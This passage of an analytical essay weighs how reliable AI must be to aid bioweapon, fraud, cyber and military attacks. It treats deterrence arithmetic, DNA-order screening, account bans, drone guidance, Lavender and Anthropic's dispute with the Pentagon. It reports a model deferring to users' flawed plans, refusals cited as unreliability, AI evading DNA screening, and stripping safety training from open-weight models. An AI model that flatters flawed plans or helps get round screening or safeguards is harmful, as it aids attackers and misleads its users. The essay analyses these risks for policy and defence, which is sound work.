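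The CB-1 finding is compatible with the trial. Anthropic says it is difficult to be sure whether a model has reached that threshold, so as a precaution it applies the safeguards as if Mythos 5 had. The trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help, even from the models of 2025.

For CB-2, the strongest evidence came from an exercise in protecting crops. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an imaginary plant disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with specialists in plant disease. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Mythos 5 seems to have made up for the missing specialist knowledge, though the exercise involved only six teams and tested only written plans.

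Mythos 5 was unreliable in other tests. Five teams used it to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and experts still found critical gaps in every plan. The model overlooked how errors build up over a long project, made mistakes that would have ruined the work if uncaught, and recovered poorly when people pointed out its errors. It also stated invented figures as confidently as real ones, so users had to recalculate the figures to know which to trust. People with more expertise got more out of the model, partly because they could tell its good ideas from its bad ones.

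An unskilled group therefore gets the least help from the model and has the most trouble checking its answers. Mythos 5 also tended to accept whatever its users proposed, even when it had found a flaw in the plan. Aum's leaders had ignored clear signs of failure, and a model like this might not have changed their minds.

Anthropic did not make any of the biological designs from these tests, so it doesn't know whether they would work. It describes its judgement as uncertain, and that judgement depends heavily on the opinions of a few experts. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, agrees that Mythos 5.1 is unlikely to have reached CB-2. But it objects that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important tests and that Anthropic reported no independent check of its conclusion, both of which are serious weaknesses.

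Outside experts disagree about the danger too. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks today's chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biological risk and worries more about models trained directly on genetic data, according to Enikos' Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that a large-scale biological weapon incident was possible within a year.

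### Ten steps at 50% and at 70%

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the number of steps in an attack helps defenders, because society can intervene at many points between someone getting information from an AI system and carrying out the attack. Those who worry more about AI reply that it may make every step easier at once, and that a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

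Suppose a project has ten steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success, and any failure ends it. The project succeeds about 0.1% of the time. If AI advice makes each step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, raising its chance to 70%, the project succeeds 2.8% of the time, or about 29 times as often.

The figure of 1.4 is also the central estimate from Hong and colleagues' trial, but their results don't establish a 29-fold increase, because the uncertainty in that estimate compounds over ten steps. At the lower end of their interval, AI would reduce the chance of success at each step to 37%, and the project would succeed about once in 20,000 attempts. At the upper end, every step would be certain to succeed.

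The trial also suggests that gains multiply less than this. If the three central tasks were independent and AI made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, people with AI would be about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three. The trial's model-based estimate is 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. AI may have helped less with these three tasks than with a typical one. The tasks were also linked, since a person good at one is likely to be good at the others. AI adds little to the overall result if it mostly helps people with steps they would have managed anyway.

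AI is also unlikely to help equally with every step. It can explain a procedure, but it can't make a supplier accept an order. If it raises the chance of success to 70% on five of the ten steps and leaves the other five at 50%, the project succeeds 0.5% of the time. If it makes one step certain and doesn't affect the rest, the project succeeds 0.2% of the time. Bleek makes roughly this point when he writes that Aum had more than enough reasons to fail.

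Retries would raise all of these figures. If the builder noticed every failed step and could repeat it once, ten steps at 50% would all succeed 5.6% of the time, which is better than ten steps at 70% without retries. But he has to recognize the failure, and each repetition takes more time and materials and may require another purchase that someone could notice.

Even with a 2.8% chance of success, a group would probably spend years of work and most of its money on nothing, though people willing to die for a cause may accept odds that a thief would not. The risk to everyone else depends on how often any group succeeds. If one group made a serious attempt every ten years, a success rate of 0.1% would mean one successful attack in about 10,000 years on average, and 2.8% would mean one in about 350 years. If AI also led ten times as many groups to try, the average would fall to about 35 years.

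These figures are invented, but they show why the need for reliability is less reassuring for biological weapons than for fraud. A fraudster who rarely succeeds goes out of business, and the few people he cheated lose some money. Biological attacks could still be among the worst dangers of AI even if nearly all of them fail, because a single success could be catastrophic.

### Screening purchases and DNA orders

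Because the chances of success at each step multiply, AI can make a project much more likely to succeed by helping with many steps, and defenders can make it much less likely by hindering several. In the example with ten steps at 70%, halving the chance of success at any five of them brings the whole project's chance back below 0.1%. A check at a single step that stops 95% of the attempts that would otherwise get past it lowers the project's chance nearly as much, to 0.14%.

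Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to put such barriers where someone building a weapon has to obtain something physical. Laboratories commonly order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can check the customer and compare the order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of these orders and closer tracking of access to dangerous materials. They would also ask trusted experts to try to get past the controls, so that governments find the gaps before an attacker does. Like a bank's checks on payments, these measures work whichever AI model the attacker used, if any.

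In June 2026, scientists and AI company executives signed an open letter calling for stricter controls on synthetic DNA, according to Enikos. By November, the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts praised with reservations, according to a *Science* article listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

Aum's history suggests that such controls can work even when they catch nobody. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared being traced, and it probably ended up with harmless material. Screening also makes each failure riskier. Unlike a rejected password, which usually has no consequences, a rejected order can lead to a visit from the police.

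However, if 19 out of 20 companies screen their orders carefully, a buyer who knows which one doesn't will go there, and the 95% barrier in the example disappears. AI might also help people disguise an order. Anthropic's tests suggest that its models can get past some screening methods, but not reliably. That might be enough for someone who could keep trying, but a supplier that reports suspicious orders could prevent further attempts after the first failure.

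Controls on AI models can add another barrier. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the general version of Mythos 5, with filters that pass requests about advanced biology to a less capable model. It gives only vetted users access to the full capabilities. RAND argues that no single safeguard is enough and recommends combining limits on access with screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence.

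All these barriers are weakest against a government. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-funded state would have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5 without its safeguards, for instance by stealing the model, though it doesn't believe states are making this a priority. A state can also make its own materials instead of ordering them, employ experts who can correct the model's mistakes, and keep trying for years without interference from its own police.

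## What being caught costs an attacker

An attacker can make do with unreliable AI only if he can continue after it fails. He can try again after a fraudulent email fools nobody, but a supplier that reports a suspicious DNA order can end a weapons project at its first failure.

Let p again be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt ends the attacker's activity, for instance because police arrest him. Let P be his chance of eventually succeeding if he keeps trying. He succeeds on the first attempt with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), he fails but can carry on, and his chance of eventually succeeding is then P again. So

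P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P,

and solving for P gives

P = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

| Chance that a failure ends his activity (d) | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| 20% | 5% | 36% | 83% |

In the top row, a much better AI system hardly helps the attacker, because even the worst one nearly always succeeds in the end. In the bottom row, raising p from 1% to 50% raises the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding from 5% to 83%. When p is small, this chance depends almost entirely on the ratio of p to d, so defenders can cancel out a doubling of p by doubling d.

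A failure ends the attacker's activity only if someone notices it, works out who was behind it, can reach him, and keeps him from starting again. If the chances of these four things are 50%, 10%, 20% and 50%, then d, the chance that a failure ends his activity, is 0.5%. The formula also assumes that the attacker never runs out of money or patience, and that d stays the same however often he fails.

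### Why the risk of arrest deters more than the sentence

Being caught can also discourage people from trying at all. The economist Gary Becker treats crime as a choice like any other. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974), he assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of anything else he could do with his time. If q is the chance of conviction, Y the income from the offence and f the punishment expressed in money, the expected utility is

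qU(Y − f) + (1 − q)U(Y),

where U measures how much the person values each outcome.

A 10% chance of one year in prison and a 1% chance of ten years have the same average sentence, about five weeks. Judges had long believed that the chance of conviction deters people more than the sentence does. In Becker's model, this is true only of people who like taking risks.

In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviews the evidence and concludes that the certainty of arrest deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. He explains that people who are arrested can lose the respect of family and friends, and perhaps a job, whatever sentence follows. In one experiment, the immediate threat of even a short time in jail strongly motivated people to pay overdue fines. The threat of much longer sentences had weaker effects. A Californian law threatened people who already had two serious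 convictions with 25 years or more for a third, but their arrest rate was only about 20% lower than that of a similar group with one such conviction. In Florida, offending did not measurably drop when people turned 18 and faced adult courts.

None of these studies looked at online crime. If their results also apply to it, longer sentences for crimes committed with AI would deter few people unless police also caught more offenders.

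### How rarely online crime leads to a charge

In the year to March 2025, police in England and Wales recorded about 1.2 million fraud offences and brought charges for 5,530, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* (2025). For computer misuse, which includes hacking, they brought charges for 61 of 55,576 offences. The table compares these rates with those for other crimes. Its last column shows how often someone with a 1% success rate would succeed before facing a charge, if each failure led to a charge at the rate for that crime.

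| Offence | Recorded offences leading to a charge | Chance of succeeding first |
|---|---|---|
| Involving a firearm | 12.0% | 8% |
| Robbery | 7.5% | 12% |
| Fraud | 0.45% | 69% |
| Computer misuse | 0.11% | 90% |

The robbery figure comes from the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026), which has no newer figures for fraud because the police are changing their reporting system. The online rates are also approximate, since some charges are for offences from earlier years.

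Police never investigate most frauds. The national centre that collects fraud reports passed only about 4% of them to local forces, because it screens out those without a promising lead. In the United States, *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 report from the think tank Third Way, put arrests at less than 1% of reported cyber incidents, and the think tank's later *Where Are We Now?* put them at three per 1,000. The American figures are rough because the country lacks comprehensive data on cybercrime, according to GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress.

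The true risk per attempt is lower still, because many crimes go unreported. The Office for National Statistics estimates from a survey that there were 4.2 million fraud incidents in England and Wales in the same year. That would mean about one charge per 760 incidents, or 0.13%. Even the survey leaves out most of the fraudulent messages that people ignored.

Most of a fraudster's risk therefore probably comes from his successes, since people who lose money have a reason to go to the police, unlike people who delete his message. This greatly affects how reliable his AI system must be. Suppose a scammer spends $1 on each AI-written conversation, makes $2,000 from each victim, and would pay $300,000 to avoid prison. A 0.13% risk of prison then costs him the equivalent of about $400. If he runs that risk only when he succeeds, each success is worth $1,600 instead of $2,000, and his break-even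 success rate rises from one in 2,000 to one in 1,600. If he instead ran that risk with every failed conversation, he would need to succeed about one time in six.

An arrest doesn't always end a criminal's activity either. Arion Kurtaj, a British hacker, used an Amazon Fire TV Stick to hack companies while on bail in a hotel, according to UA.News' *US court jails Briton for six years over $11m cryptocurrency theft*. Cameron Wagenius, an American soldier, helped steal call records from the phone company AT&T. When police arrested one of his alleged partners, he threatened to leak more. After pleading guilty himself, he was caught looking for weaknesses in the prison system's network, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (2026). Neither man is known to have used AI.

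### Chatbot records as evidence

A person who plans a crime with a chatbot creates a written record of the plan. In February 2026, Deron Lewis-Payne robbed a bank in Omaha, Nebraska, of about $9,175 at gunpoint. He had asked ChatGPT about police response times and how to get ammunition as a convicted felon. Police found these questions on his phone, but they identified him from camera footage of his uncovered face, his red sandals and his car's number plate. A court sentenced him to ten years and one month, according to Pulse Nigeria's *American man uses ChatGPT to plan bank robbery*.

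In another case, Darren Zhou, a former financial analyst in Florida, described to ChatGPT how he might kill his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI alerted the FBI before anyone was attacked and gave it two months of his chats, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT*. Lopez (2026) reports in *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* that police arrested Zhou in May 2026, and that he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. If he had kept the plan to himself or used a model on his own computer, no company would have seen it.

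Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026) reports that police in Sydney have charged a man over a theft of court data, and allege that a chatbot helped him write code and gave him "coaching". Cases like this can't show how often people use AI for crime without being caught, because only those who are caught appear in court.

### What a banned account costs

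AI companies catch many more people than the police do, but they can usually only close those people's accounts. Anthropic's study of malicious cyber activity covered 832 accounts, only some of those the company banned over the same period. Anthropic found them through automatic safeguards and its own investigators.

Companies also find offenders through mistakes made elsewhere. OpenAI discovered a scam operation in Cambodia after a tip from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Since the tip came from a messaging service, the scammers had probably already contacted people. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a case in which someone had reportedly sent phishing emails from the address used to register a ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes how members of a covert influence campaign revealed their security precautions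 by asking ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports.

Suppose an attacker succeeds in 1% of attempts, and each failure has a 10% chance of getting him banned. If a ban always stopped him, he would have a 9% chance of succeeding first. If only one ban in 100 stopped him and he otherwise opened a new account, his chance would be 91%. With 99 failures for every success, he would go through about ten accounts, and at $50 each they would add about $500 to the cost of a success. A spammer who makes $49 per order would lose money, but $500 is a small fraction of the $370,000 that one group extorted from AT&T.

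Some offenders return after being caught. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes "recidivism" by an influence operation that probably originated in Russia. The operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes another group that used more than one model. If one company bans such a group, the group may lose only some of its tools.

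A banned user can also switch to an open-weight model, which has no account to close. Zhuo and colleagues point out that a developer can't update such a model's safeguards once people have downloaded it, and that users can cheaply remove much of its safety training by training it further. It is hard to know how many banned users switch, because the company that banned them can no longer see what they do. Switching lowers d, but it usually lowers p too, because the attacker has to accept a less capable model. If p falls from 10% to 5% and d falls from 10% to 1%, the attacker's chance of succeeding before he is stopped rises from 53% to 84%.

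### Attributing attacks to governments

Attribution means working out who was behind an attack or attempted attack. The answer is often uncertain to some degree. In the phishing case, OpenAI said only that the accounts' activity overlapped with that of known groups and looked "consistent with PRC intelligence requirements", meaning the interests of China's government. That may be enough to close an account, but a court would need more evidence to convict a particular person.

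An attacker who works for a government that protects him may avoid arrest even when investigators are certain who he is. Anthropic could ban the accounts of the Chinese group it caught in 2025, but it could not arrest the operators. When such a group is caught, it mainly loses accounts, tools and secrecy, and it may also cause its government diplomatic trouble.

The Russian operation, which OpenAI did not establish was run by the Russian government, returned after it was exposed, so exposure doesn't always change behaviour. One case can't show how often exposure fails. Published cases probably overstate how many groups come back, because a group that gives up after a company exposes it leaves nothing further to report.

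### More attempts, but also more traces

AI could lower every attacker's risk of arrest by increasing the total amount of crime. Police in England and Wales were already falling behind. *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (Knowles, 2026) reports that each specialist in cyber and economic crime had an average of 448 fraud and computer misuse offences to deal with last year, up from about 311 in 2020. If AI led to ten times as many attempts and the number of arrests stayed the same, an average chance of arrest per attempt (d) of 1% would fall to 0.1%. An attacker with a 1% success rate would then have a 91% chance of succeeding before being arrested, up from 50%, even if his own AI system hadn't improved.

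An attacker who makes ten times as many attempts as others leaves more failures for investigators to connect. A thousand phishing emails from the same source could reveal his working hours, accounts and favourite phrases, even though a single email may reveal nothing. Suppose his first failure has a one in 10,000 chance of ending his activity, his second has a two in 10,000 chance, and so on. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, he has about a 66% chance of succeeding before he is stopped. If the risk stayed at one in 10,000 per failure, his chance would be 99%.

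Failed attempts can also use up an attacker's methods. Once a defender notices an attack that relies on an unknown software flaw, the software's maker can fix the flaw for everybody. An attacker with ten such methods, each of which has a 1% chance of success and stops working after one failure, has less than a 10% chance of succeeding, even if nobody identifies him. AI helps him here only if it finds new methods faster than defenders make the old ones useless.

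Automation can also keep the offender away from the scene of the crime. A robber has to enter the bank, but someone who directs an AI agent can be in another country. He may also need fewer accomplices who could inform on him. But he often depends on an AI company that can read his instructions. Even if he runs a model on his own computer, police who seize the computer may find his records.

### Attackers who do not fear punishment

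As Nagin notes, the certainty of arrest deters people only if what follows is unpleasant enough. Someone who expects to die in an attack has no reason to fear being sentenced for it. In Becker's formula, the punishment f is close to zero for him, so raising the chance of conviction afterwards does little to deter him.

Even if an attacker is willing to die, police can still stop him before he attacks. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 20% chance of ending his activity, he has about a 5% chance of succeeding before he is caught, however little he values his life. Even Aum Shinrikyo dismantled its weapons facilities when it expected a police raid. An attacker who is willing to die therefore still needs reliable AI for any preparations that could expose him, because an arrest would prevent the attack.

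## Military and state users

Soldiers and government hackers rarely risk arrest for attacking another country, but their failures can still do serious damage to their own side. A weapon may hit the army's own troops, or an intrusion may reveal a secret method to the enemy. Other failures barely hurt the state, because the weapon was cheap or the victims were another country's civilians. No single standard of reliability covers military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor left out of their analysis.

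### Cheap drones in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine rely heavily on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by video, usually straight into the target. Many miss because jamming cuts the link as the drone gets close, hills block the signal, or the picture reaches the pilot two or three seconds late. In *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, operators at the front say that missions with small, cheap drones typically succeed only 10% to 15% of the time. Highly skilled pilots reach 30% to 50%.

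Once the pilot finds a target on the screen and flips a switch, AI guidance software on the drone steers it for the last part of the flight, even if the link to the pilot fails. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module that does this for $50 to $100. According to CSIS, such guidance raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, and units often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent. If each unguided drone has an independent 15% chance of hitting, eight of them have a 73% chance of at least one hit, about the same as one guided drone.

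The figures come from interviews, though, and many of the interviewees make or sell the technology. The founder of The Fourth Law told the Kyiv Independent that his products had raised one brigade's hit rate from 20% to 80%, but the results were preliminary. A hit also means only that the drone strikes within a "reasonable radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it.

Suppose an unguided drone costs $500 and guidance adds $100.

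| Drone | Hit rate | Cost per drone | Average cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, ordinary pilot | 15% | $500 | $3,300 |
| Unguided, highly skilled pilot | 40% | $500 | $1,250 |
| Guided | 75% | $600 | $800 |

At these prices, guidance saves money for an ordinary pilot's unit if it raises the hit rate from 15% to more than 18%. If destroying a vehicle is worth $100,000 to the army, a guided drone breaks even at a hit rate of 0.6%. The pilot sits kilometres away and can usually launch another drone, so a miss costs little more than the drone.

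A miss matters more when there is no time for another attempt. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak veteran who served in a Ukrainian drone unit, estimated that its strike missions succeeded 20% to 30% of the time, according to Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower*. A unit with plenty of drones and a stationary target can keep trying, so the article is too general when it claims that a military can't succeed if it does what it needs to do only one-fifth of the time. But if a tank will reach a trench before the unit can launch a third drone, two drones with a 20% hit rate stop it only 36% of the time, compared with 94% for two with a 75% hit rate.

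Russia accepts an even lower hit rate from the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that costs about $35,000. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* reports that fewer than 10% hit their target, so each hit costs more than $350,000, but the Shahed is still the most cost-effective weapon Russia uses for long-range strikes. Mass launches also wear down Ukraine's air defences, so even the drones Ukraine shoots down are of some use to Russia.

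An army can tolerate misses, so it can approve a drone after very little testing. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry had seven companies fly their guided drones at a moving armoured vehicle. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their drones for procurement, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. A drone with a 50% hit rate would have a 50% chance of passing. The feedback speed limit therefore constrains armies far less than hospitals. The ministry says hits with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year.

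In all these cases a person still chooses the target. A drone that chose its own target could do its owner much more harm. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could make an error on the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians. If hitting an enemy vehicle is worth $100,000 to an army and hitting its own troops costs it $10 million, the guided drone gains the army about $74,000 per flight on average. The army would lose all of that gain if the drone attacked its own side more than about once in 130 flights. This calculation includes attacks on civilians only to the extent that the army counts them as a cost.

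### Lavender

The best-known reports of AI in target selection concern Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at its peak it marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. The army checked a sample of several hundred, found that the system was right about 90% of the time, then approved it for wide use. Officers told Abraham that they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

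The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

The two accounts differ most over how Lavender's names were checked. Suppose that 10% of the names are wrong, and that analysts accept every correct name and catch nine out of ten wrong ones. About 1% of the accepted targets are then wrong. If the analysts check only whether the person is a man, they miss nearly all the wrongly listed men, and the share stays close to 10%, or about 3,700 people out of 37,000. Outsiders can't confirm either the error rate or how carefully officers normally checked.

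Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and would take 18 people about a year at an hour each. If an hour were enough to find every mistake, analysts would spend ten hours for each wrongly listed person they spared. Almost anyone who valued that person's life would think the check worthwhile, but an army concerned only about wasting a bomb might not. The officers told Abraham that the army preferred cheap, unguided bombs for low-ranking suspects.

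International humanitarian law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A state that kills civilians may also lose allies, face legal cases and drive more people to join its enemies. But these consequences are uncertain and usually come long after an officer has approved the strike. They put much less pressure on the officer than the risk of bombing his own unit would.

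Errors can also enter before a target list exists. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, warn that mistakes accumulate when one AI system feeds another. Israeli forces used language models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although such models are known to be less accurate in Arabic than in English. Another algorithm estimated how many civilians were in an area from mobile phone data, but it didn't allow for phones that were switched off or children who had none, so it could undercount civilians and make a strike look more acceptable than it was.

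### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department reissued in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get input from an operator. Its design must also make unintended attacks unlikely and limit their consequences.

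Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement for urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks, where people may be too slow to respond.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate, so officials have to decide for each weapon how much testing is enough. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which only guide themselves to a target an operator has chosen, from the senior review. Ukraine's guided FPV drones would probably qualify. Under the directive's definitions, a database that suggests names isn't a weapon, and a person who approves a name after 20 seconds has still selected the target. An army could therefore comply with the rules on autonomous weapons while relying almost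 entirely on a machine's output to decide whom to kill, although the laws of war would still apply.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow every lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine were vital, and that fully autonomous ones might prove necessary too. But he thought the best AI models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability.

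TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon wanted the models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. A Pentagon spokesman had denied this. He said the Pentagon had no interest in weapons that operated without human involvement, and he objected to a company deciding which lawful operations the Pentagon could carry out.

On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which barred its products from the department's contracts. The government's argument in court was also about reliability. According to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the department feared people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. As evidence, the department cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's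 statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use.

Amodei was worried about a model that attacks the wrong target, and the department about a model that refuses to help. A refusal is obvious at once, so a soldier who can turn to another model or a colleague may lose only a few seconds. If he has neither and a missile is on its way, the refusal could kill him. A strike on the wrong people may go unnoticed until it is too late, and nobody can undo it. Restrictions that prevent some wrongful strikes could therefore be justified even if they cause many refusals where the army has a fallback, but not during an air defence battle.

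There was little evidence that Claude was unreliable in this sense. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The appeals court still found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory issue updates.

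On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the first designation, which the judge called "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the law behind the first designation defines a supply-chain risk in terms of sabotage by an "adversary", while the law behind the second covers interference by "any person". The appeals court also concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the second designation, rather than its public statements about AI safety.

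By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling, but the second designation remained in force. The court decided only that the government's concern was reasonable, and it deferred to the government on national security. It did not find that Claude was less reliable than other models, or that any model was reliable enough for an autonomous weapon.

### Stuxnet, NotPetya and control

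A state may need the software it uses in a cyber operation to act only on the intended computer. Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, shows how much effort this can take. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. Inside a network, Stuxnet searched for particular Siemens controllers connected to motors that ran at the speeds of centrifuges. If it found them, it changed the motors' speeds while showing the plant's operators normal readings. Its makers also limited how many computers each infected USB stick could infect, and set a date in June 2012 after which it would stop spreading.

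These controls only partly worked. Stuxnet escaped and infected about 100,000 computers, but it did almost no damage outside Natanz because so few machines matched its target. The escape still harmed the operation, because security researchers discovered the program in 2010 and analyzed it, and Microsoft fixed the previously unknown Windows flaws it relied on.

NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released in June 2017, had far fewer limits. It entered Ukrainian companies through an update to popular accounting software, then spread on its own between machines and made their data unusable. It soon reached companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk, the drug maker Merck and Russia's own state oil company, Rosneft. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion.

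In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that improving a cyber operation's speed, intensity or control tends to worsen at least one of the other two, because the operation has to exploit flaws in someone else's systems without being noticed. Attackers who hurry have less time to learn how the target works, so they are more likely to make mistakes. A larger effect usually requires reaching more systems or more sensitive ones, which takes longer and increases the risk of discovery or unintended damage. Maschmeyer concludes that most cyber operations are too slow, too weak or too unpredictable to achieve much strategically.

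Stuxnet took years to prepare and achieved a precise effect. NotPetya spread fast and did enormous damage, but its makers could not control where it spread. AI could weaken Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control by finding flaws and studying a target's systems much faster. But an unreliable AI agent could reduce control if it misidentified a machine or went beyond its instructions. The Chinese state group that used Claude in 2025 kept people in charge of the main decisions, which is one way to gain speed without giving up all control.

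How much control a government wants over an operation depends on how much of the damage it expects to bear. Suppose an operation is worth $100 million to a government but has a 5% chance of spreading and doing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so the operation is a loss for the world as a whole. The government still gains if it expects to bear less than a fifth of the damage, for example through sanctions or retaliation. That share is smaller when it is unclear who was responsible. Western governments blamed Russia for NotPetya, imposed sanctions and charged several intelligence officers, but Russia bore only a small part of the damage.

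### Whether competition lowers the standard

Armed forces have good reason to demand reliable AI, since failures can kill their own soldiers, reveal their methods or escalate a conflict. Khlaaf and West, researchers at the AI Now Institute, think belief in an arms race with China is nonetheless pushing the United States towards lower standards.

Khlaaf and West draw a comparison with the Cold War. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr helped build the first atomic bombs and supported their use against Japan, but he also developed methods for deciding how much risk from nuclear power a society should accept. He thought engineers should estimate the risks and democratic institutions should decide which were acceptable. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies now do both. In their view, the companies replace tests of a particular system in a particular setting with general measures of what a model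 can do, then use the race with China to justify deploying the model quickly.

Traditional safety engineering sets a maximum failure rate for each use. In the scale of safety levels that Khlaaf and West reproduce, a system at the lowest level may fail on up to one demand in ten, and one at the third level on no more than one in 1,000. These levels apply to safety equipment such as emergency shutdown systems, so they don't transfer directly to a list of military targets. As a rough comparison, though, Lavender's reported 10% error rate would only just meet the lowest level.

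Competition can be added to the break-even formula as W, what it costs an army to do without the AI system while its enemy uses one. Leaving out the cost of checking, the break-even success rate becomes

p* = (L + c − W) / (V + L).

If a success is worth 10 to the army, a failure is worth −90 and the attempt itself uses no resources, the army needs a success rate of 90%. If the loss from doing without the system (W) is 40, the required rate falls to 50%. A lower standard can therefore be reasonable in a war. Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia, so W is large and visible for every task that it can't give to a machine. The United States is not fighting China, and its estimate of W depends largely on predictions about what AI will do for each side. Khlaaf and West's objection is strongest in the American case, because companies that sell AI have an interest in making W look large.

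They also argue that lower standards would weaken the armed forces that adopt them. Military systems built on commercial models may inherit the models' security flaws, and an enemy could tamper with the training data. The models also tend to fail in situations unlike those in their training data, and such situations are common in war. If so, competition gives an army reason to be careful as well as to hurry. But the army may discover these flaws only after it depends on the system.

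Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a standard for AI because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. Comparing AI with soldiers, who also make mistakes, still has some use, since a system that kills fewer civilians than soldiers would is better in at least that respect. But the average doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Soldiers' mistakes vary from one person to the next, whereas all the copies of one model may make the same mistake on the same day.

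The evidence so far suggests that competition lowers standards most where failures harm other people. Ukrainian units accept missed targets but still have a pilot choose what to attack. In Gaza, if Abraham's sources are right, the Israeli army accepted a known error rate in deciding whom to attack, and civilians suffered most of the harm. We can't infer much from either case about what these armies would tolerate in a system that could easily kill their own soldiers.

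Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because a single false launch could destroy the country responsible. Since 1968, the United States has required the chance of a warhead detonating by accident in normal conditions to be below one in a billion over its lifetime. Warning systems have been much less reliable. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A system that checked for missiles once a minute and was wrong once in a million checks would raise a false alarm about every two years. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

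## AI systems that act without authorization

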